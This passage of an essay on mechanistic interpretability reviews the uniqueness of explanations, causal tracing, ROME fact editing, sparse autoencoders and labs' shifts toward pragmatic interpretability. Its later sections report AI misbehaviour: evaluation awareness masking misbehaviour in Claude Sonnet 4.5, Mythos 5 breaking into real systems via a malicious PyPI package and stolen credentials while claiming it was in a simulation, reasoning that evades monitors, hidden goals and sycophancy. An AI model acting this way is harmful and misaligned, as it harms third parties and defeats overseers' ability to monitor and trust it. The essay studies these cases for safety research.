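Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures are alike. If she does this by checking each pair and comparing the results, she should also succeed with pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A mapping designed around a fixed list of pictures gives no reason to expect her to succeed with arrows. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mapping failed on new names, which is the kind of evidence that would reveal a mapping designed this way.

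Geiger and colleagues think linear mappings may be partly justified because later layers can easily use information stored linearly. They knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable nonlinearly, although some small recurrent networks do. Testing explanations on new inputs is a good way to reject contrived ones, but it does not ensure a unique explanation, because two may predict the new cases equally well.

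Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a stronger position in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that the steps by which a network computes its output already contain an explanation of its behaviour, and that researchers should try to extract it. They count an explanation as faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations, and matching the outputs alone is not enough.

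This is a reasonable goal, and it would exclude an XOR formula that gives the right answers through steps the network never takes. But a network's steps are lists of numbers, while the steps in a readable explanation are statements such as "the right pair matches". Comparing them requires a translation, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows how much the choice of translation matters.

### Better data and weaker requirements

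Researchers can also narrow the choice of explanations by collecting more informative evidence. Guo and colleagues prove that activations alone do not generally determine what an intervention will do, so interventions can exclude explanations that observation cannot. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, where only a magnet reveals that one is magnetised.

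Paired texts can help in a similar way. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from how activations change between two related texts. Suppose that making a review more positive adds a vector a to the activation, and changing its subject from films to food adds a vector b. If every pair of texts changes both, the data contain only a + b, and more pairs of the same kind cannot separate the two. If the pairs vary enough in which concepts they change, the method provably recovers each concept's direction, up to order and scale.

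For refusal, this would require pairs in which harmfulness changes without topic and tone always changing too. Such pairs are hard to write, but researchers can at least learn from the guarantee what kind of data they lack.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that editing a piece of knowledge requires individual directions, but steering may require only the group of directions that a concept occupies. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove a related result about such groups, which they call blocks.

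When SAEs divide the same plane into different features, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, the plane has a stable meaning but the individual features do not. Zaghw and colleagues prove a related result for explanations that match each concept to a whole block of coordinates. Every such explanation remains valid under any reversible change of coordinates within the blocks, and under any reordering of the coordinates, provided that the researcher updates the mapping to match. They also prove that any other reversible change invalidates at least one such explanation.

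Relabelling (A, B) as (D, B) can break an explanation because it mixes two blocks. Setting A to 0 is a simple intervention in the original coordinates, but in the new ones it means setting D equal to B, which doesn't set anything to a fixed value.

The theorem supports steering with a whole group of related features rather than just one. But it takes the blocks and the explanation as given, so it does not help find them. In a test on artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues made edits in one autoencoder and transferred them to four others. The errors were only slightly larger than the autoencoders' ordinary reconstruction errors. They had excluded six more autoencoders that reconstructed the data too poorly.

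### Quantities that do not depend on coordinates

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, look for a quantity that stays the same whatever coordinates a researcher chooses. They treat the layers of a transformer as steps in time and choose a list of measurements, Ψ, to make on the residual stream at one token. They then fit a linear rule for how the measurements change from one layer to the next:

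Ψ(next layer) = A Ψ(this layer) + B u

Here u is what the attention heads add to the stream, and A and B are tables of numbers. Changing the coordinates changes A but not its eigenvalues, which are the factors by which particular combinations of measurements grow or shrink from one layer to the next.

For example, if a rule doubles one measurement and halves another, its table has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees can change the rows to (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25), but the eigenvalues are still 2 and 0.5.

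Dhor and Chen prove that the eigenvalues are unique apart from their order, and that researchers can estimate them from M samples with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so four times as much data halves the error. They call this property spectral identifiability because the full set of eigenvalues is known as the spectrum.

The main theorem assumes that the linear rule can describe how the chosen measurements change in terms of those measurements alone, which is only approximately true in real models. It also assumes that the attention inputs vary in every direction and that no two eigenvalues are equal, although another version does not require the last condition.

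The result also depends on choices that are not fixed by the theorem. The eigenvalues are unique for a given set of measurements, but a different set may have different eigenvalues. Dhor and Chen also treat what attention adds as an outside input, although the model computes it partly from the same stream. When they removed the part of this input that the measurements could predict, the eigenvalues shifted five to nine times as much as they differed between two halves of the data.

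The estimates converged in experiments on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, but at the predicted rate only in Qwen3-8B. The directions associated with the eigenvalues predicted the effects of ablations on the indirect object task better than random directions did, but worse than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

Dhor and Chen conclude that the identifiable properties are not the easiest ones for people to read. The spectrum may be useful as a fingerprint of a model, but it does not describe the pathway behind a behaviour.

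### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues cite them as a reason to question whether an explanation of a network has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict or control what the network does.

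Joshi and colleagues reply that passing one set of tests justifies confidence in an explanation elsewhere only if those tests have ruled out explanations that would fail elsewhere. Suppose two explanations of why a model refuses requests fit every prompt researchers have tried. One is that the model recognises harmful intentions, and the other is that it recognises words that often appear in harmful requests. Either might help someone steer the model, but they predict different responses to a harmful request in innocent language.

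Unlike the two formulations of mechanics, these accounts can't both be right, and a new prompt could help decide between them. A practical standard would therefore allow several explanations, as long as they agree on the cases that matter. That would be enough for many uses, but it is weaker than isolating the exact pathway.

A perfect score does not prove that an explanation is unique. Méloux and colleagues give counterexamples for circuits that reproduce a network's outputs and for algorithms that pass every interchange intervention. Sutter and colleagues go further, proving that any algorithm that performs the task can achieve a perfect interchange score if the mapping between the algorithm and the network is unrestricted.

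These results don't show that a large language model would still have many serious rival explanations after researchers restrict the mapping, test it on new inputs and combine several kinds of evidence. Nobody can list all the candidates in a model of that size. The interchangeable circuits in Pythia show that ambiguity about the exact parts also occurs outside toy networks. But those circuits seemed to share one mechanism, so researchers may be able to agree on the mechanism without agreeing on which parts carry it out.

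## Use in editing models and investigating misbehaviour

If researchers have found the pathway behind a behaviour, editing that pathway should change the behaviour more effectively than editing another part of the model. Facts are a convenient test case because researchers can try to replace a true answer with a false one and measure how well they succeed.

### Locating and editing a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for locating facts in a model. The researcher runs a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then runs it again after adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

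The researcher then copies activations from the clean run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

tracing effect = (restored − noisy) / (clean − noisy)

If restoring a group of layers raises the probability to 0.5, the effect is 0.499 / 0.922, or 0.54. Meng and colleagues found that the effects were largest, on average, for MLP blocks in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

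They used this result to design an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP block. The block's last table of weights, W, turns a list of hidden values k into an output Wk. To make the block produce a new output v whenever k appears, one can replace W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, while hidden values at right angles to k produce the same output as before. (ROME also corrects for relationships between different subjects' hidden values.) In principle, the model then places the Space Needle in Paris without changing where it places other landmarks. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J always produced the new fact but also spoiled nearly 90 per cent of answers about similar subjects.

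Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and edits made in the middle layers carried over best to reworded prompts, much as causal tracing had suggested. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how a model stores facts.

### Checking one fact at a time

That match was between averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether it held for individual ones, using 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. They edited each fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at the same layer. If p is the probability of the new, false answer, their measure of success was

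(p after the edit − p before) / (1 − p before)

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with larger causal tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, tracing effects had almost no relationship with editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8. Causal tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits between layers 4 and 9 generally worked.

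The 94.7 per cent figure is less remarkable than it looks, because ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. Most of the variation must therefore come from the difference between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But they found the same lack of a relationship between tracing results and editing success with other editing methods, measures and models, so near-perfect scores are unlikely to be the whole reason. If an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

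Causal tracing restores the true answer on a noisy prompt, whereas editing makes the model give a false answer on a clean one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of editing to see whether tracing results would better predict editing success when the two tasks were more alike. In the closest variant, they edited the weights so that the model would give the true answer despite the noise. Tracing then helped predict which edits worked, but only a little. Always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

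### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

An edit can succeed while leaving the original fact in place, by raising the new answer's logit above the original's. Suppose an MLP block in layer 15 adds 6 points to the logit of "Seattle". If an edit in layer 6 leads to an extra 10 points for "Paris", the model will answer "Paris" even though layer 15 works as before. Every layer writes to the same residual stream, so edits in many layers can have this effect. The last layer is probably an exception because no attention heads remain to carry the change from the subject to the end of the prompt.

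Tracing also measures activations, while ROME changes weights. Restoring the activations at layer 10 may bring back "Seattle" only because the model retrieved the fact in layer 3 and passed it along. Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study where a model carries information, but their result shows that knowing this doesn't necessarily show where to intervene.

ROME may not edit facts at all. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested edits such as making Rome the capital of Canada. A model that had learned this should also say that Rome is the capital of Canada when asked about Rome, and an edit about treating a toothache should carry over to other words for a toothache. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, ROME did much worse on such tests than on the edited sentences. Many facts also lacked the pattern of tracing effects that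 the original account relied on. ROME could also make GPT-2 XL write the ungrammatical "The authors near the taxi drivers is", which suggests that it changes which word follows a phrase, whether or not the phrase states a fact.

Changing the answer is therefore a lenient test of whether someone has found a mechanism, and a stricter one is to remove the old fact so thoroughly that it can't easily return. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), by Guo, Syed and colleagues, compared several ways of choosing which parts of a model to train when removing or replacing facts. Choosing the parts that look up a subject's attributes worked better than choosing parts by their effect on the output. The changes held up better when the researchers asked for the fact in a different format, and the model relearned the removed facts more slowly.

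That result supports the original prediction, but only for localisation guided by an account of the mechanism. The researchers had a fairly detailed account of factual recall, in which early MLP blocks look up information and later parts of the model extract the answer. Without it, they would not have known which of the many influential parts to choose. The result also fits *Circuit-Diff*, where features that could produce a new answer were easier to find than those behind the old one.

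### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

SAEs can be tested in a similar way, because features closer to the concepts a model uses should help people detect or control those concepts. Simple methods did better than SAEs in the first *AxBench* results, and two groups found much the same in 2025 when they used SAE features to classify text.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. The team expected a classifier built from a few readable sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to handle unfamiliar requests better, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that this prediction was largely wrong. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget things.

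Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE classifiers in conditions that should have favoured them: few training examples, very unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE classifiers did best on some datasets. But when the researchers picked the most promising method for each dataset, including SAE classifiers among the options did not consistently improve results over using ordinary methods alone.

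Part of the explanation may be that SAEs leave out information. If an activation shifts in some direction whenever a request is harmful, but the SAE has no feature for that direction, the shift ends up in the reconstruction error. A classifier that uses only the SAE's features can't use that information. An ordinary probe takes the whole activation as input, so it can learn the direction from labelled examples.

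These tests measure detection, so they provide little evidence about which features the model uses. But the results weaken one practical argument for SAEs, that features found without labels would be more useful for working with a model than directions found with labels.

SAEs have been more useful when researchers did not know what to look for. Nanda and colleagues say SAEs helped researchers discover a hidden goal and find that models represent whether they know about a person or thing. OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature is another example, because nobody had set out to look for a persona.

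In a 2025 study, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. The exercise is a good test of whether a set of tools helps people understand a model, but it can't show how much SAEs contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

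### Steering against evaluation awareness

Nanda and colleagues' main example of useful interpretability is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that did not depend on SAEs. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so it might have behaved worse in ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers built a direction for evaluation awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

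This helped Anthropic assess a leading model before release, even though the researchers did not know how the model recognises tests or how that recognition changes its behaviour. SAEs did no better than the simple direction.

The lack of a pathway makes the 8 per cent harder to interpret. That figure is a fair estimate of how the model would behave outside a test only if subtracting the direction removed evaluation awareness and did nothing else. If the direction also carried some general caution, subtracting it would make the model misbehave more often for a different reason. Nanda and colleagues describe ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty for this kind of work.

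### What internal evidence added after the 2026 incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

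Throughout this incident, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic later concluded that it should not have used the model's own statements to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

Most of the evidence that changed the investigators' conclusion came from experiments on the text. They restarted the model from various points in the transcript and edited what it had seen. Stronger signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. When the investigators showed fresh copies of the model individual outputs from the incident without the preceding text, the copies were much more likely to read them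 as coming from a real system.

Analyses of the model's activations gave weak evidence for the same conclusion, suggesting that some of its statements might have been inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state justified. Such evidence is hard to interpret because a model that writes "this network is not real" has to represent the idea of a real network, so an active feature for real systems would not by itself contradict the sentence.

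Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports that, according to interpretability analyses, the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Even if that is right, the awareness might restrain the model, encourage it or have no effect. To find out, researchers would have to intervene on the representation, as they did with emotion and persona vectors in Mythos Preview, an earlier model.

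The investigators also searched Anthropic's training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and did not find a single root cause. They found examples of it in training transcripts, but it did not become more common during training. Adding more training environments aimed at alignment reduced it. Tracing a complete pathway through Mythos 5 would not have revealed the origin on its own, because it would show how the finished model reasons but not which training examples made it reason that way.

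Behavioural tests also have limits. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Since they were right, the test could not show whether they would have reached the same conclusion about a real network. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the original incident because it too accepted the reasoning. A reliable reading of the model's internal state would help in both cases, even if nobody could trace how the model reached that state.

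Demand for such investigations is growing. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 also went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute, affecting real people and organisations. This time the testers had deliberately enabled internet access.

### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had dropped full reverse-engineering as its main aim and moved to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now start from a problem that matters for safety, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. They turn to more complicated tools only when these fail.

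One reason was the team's experience with SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the researchers could not tell what a smaller error meant for understanding a model, and they learned more from trying to use SAEs on practical tasks.

They also list technical obstacles. Dictionaries still leave substantial errors, and when researchers remove one part of a model, other parts compensate. Models now work through long chains of reasoning, often using outside tools, so a single behaviour may involve thousands of separate predictions. Models designed to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace ordinary frontier models.

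Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". The team is more cautious in its own statement, which describes full reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and does not rule out success with more time and investment. The team wants results within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive within two to five years. Someone who expects to have much longer could accept all of the team's evidence and still choose differently.

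Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026 with *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which says the team had focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying models at other levels of abstraction.

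Lindsey mostly argues that the work is needed, because Anthropic has to explain incidents like those involving Mythos 5 and people may become less able to spot problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The team therefore wants to detect misalignment from activations and find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

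The new priorities still involve studying mechanisms, since finding a cause can require a good deal of pathway tracing, but they change when the tracing can stop. An investigator who wants to know why a model ignored a warning may need only to identify one representation and show that it affected the decision, and can leave the rest of the network unexplained.

### The case for continuing

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) discusses the objection that a model's explanation must become more complicated as the model becomes more capable, until it is useless. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to understand. The comparison is encouraging, though nobody designed the algorithms that training produced. Biologists also seldom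 need to know the exact role of every molecule before they can treat a disease.

Potts answers another objection, that understanding models has not improved AI, by pointing to the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. That discovery led to better designs for a different type of language model. He finds the objection about safety harder to answer, and wrote that he still had no success story to point to. When an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the problem.

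The work on Sonnet 4.5 came soon afterwards and is a reasonable candidate for one. But it supports the pragmatic side more than the ambitious side, because a single steering direction was enough. Potts would rely on extensive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

The post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability by its results on practical tasks. It argues that work aimed at understanding takes extra effort, which puts it at a disadvantage against methods that treat the model as a black box. According to the post, the research that survives will be whatever improves the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. This is a real risk, because a probe can score best on every detection benchmark without helping anyone understand how a model comes to refuse a request. But practical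 tasks can be broader than this. Nanda and colleagues would also accept predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving someone, which is a fair test of a proposed mechanism.

Two months before Anthropic's announcement, Cammarata argued that neurons are readable. He thinks the prospects for understanding whole networks are much better than most researchers had feared. If so, some of the obstacles DeepMind lists, such as reconstruction errors, come from SAEs rather than from the models.

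Neither laboratory has shown that exact isolation is impossible. Short timelines, recent incidents and the usefulness of simple steering are reasons for researchers to work on something else, and would be good reasons even if full reverse-engineering were certain to succeed in 20 years. Reconstruction errors and compensating parts are evidence about feasibility, but they show only that particular methods have fallen short so far. The mathematical results on uniqueness are more directly relevant to whether a pathway can be exact, but neither laboratory cites them as a reason for changing its research direction.
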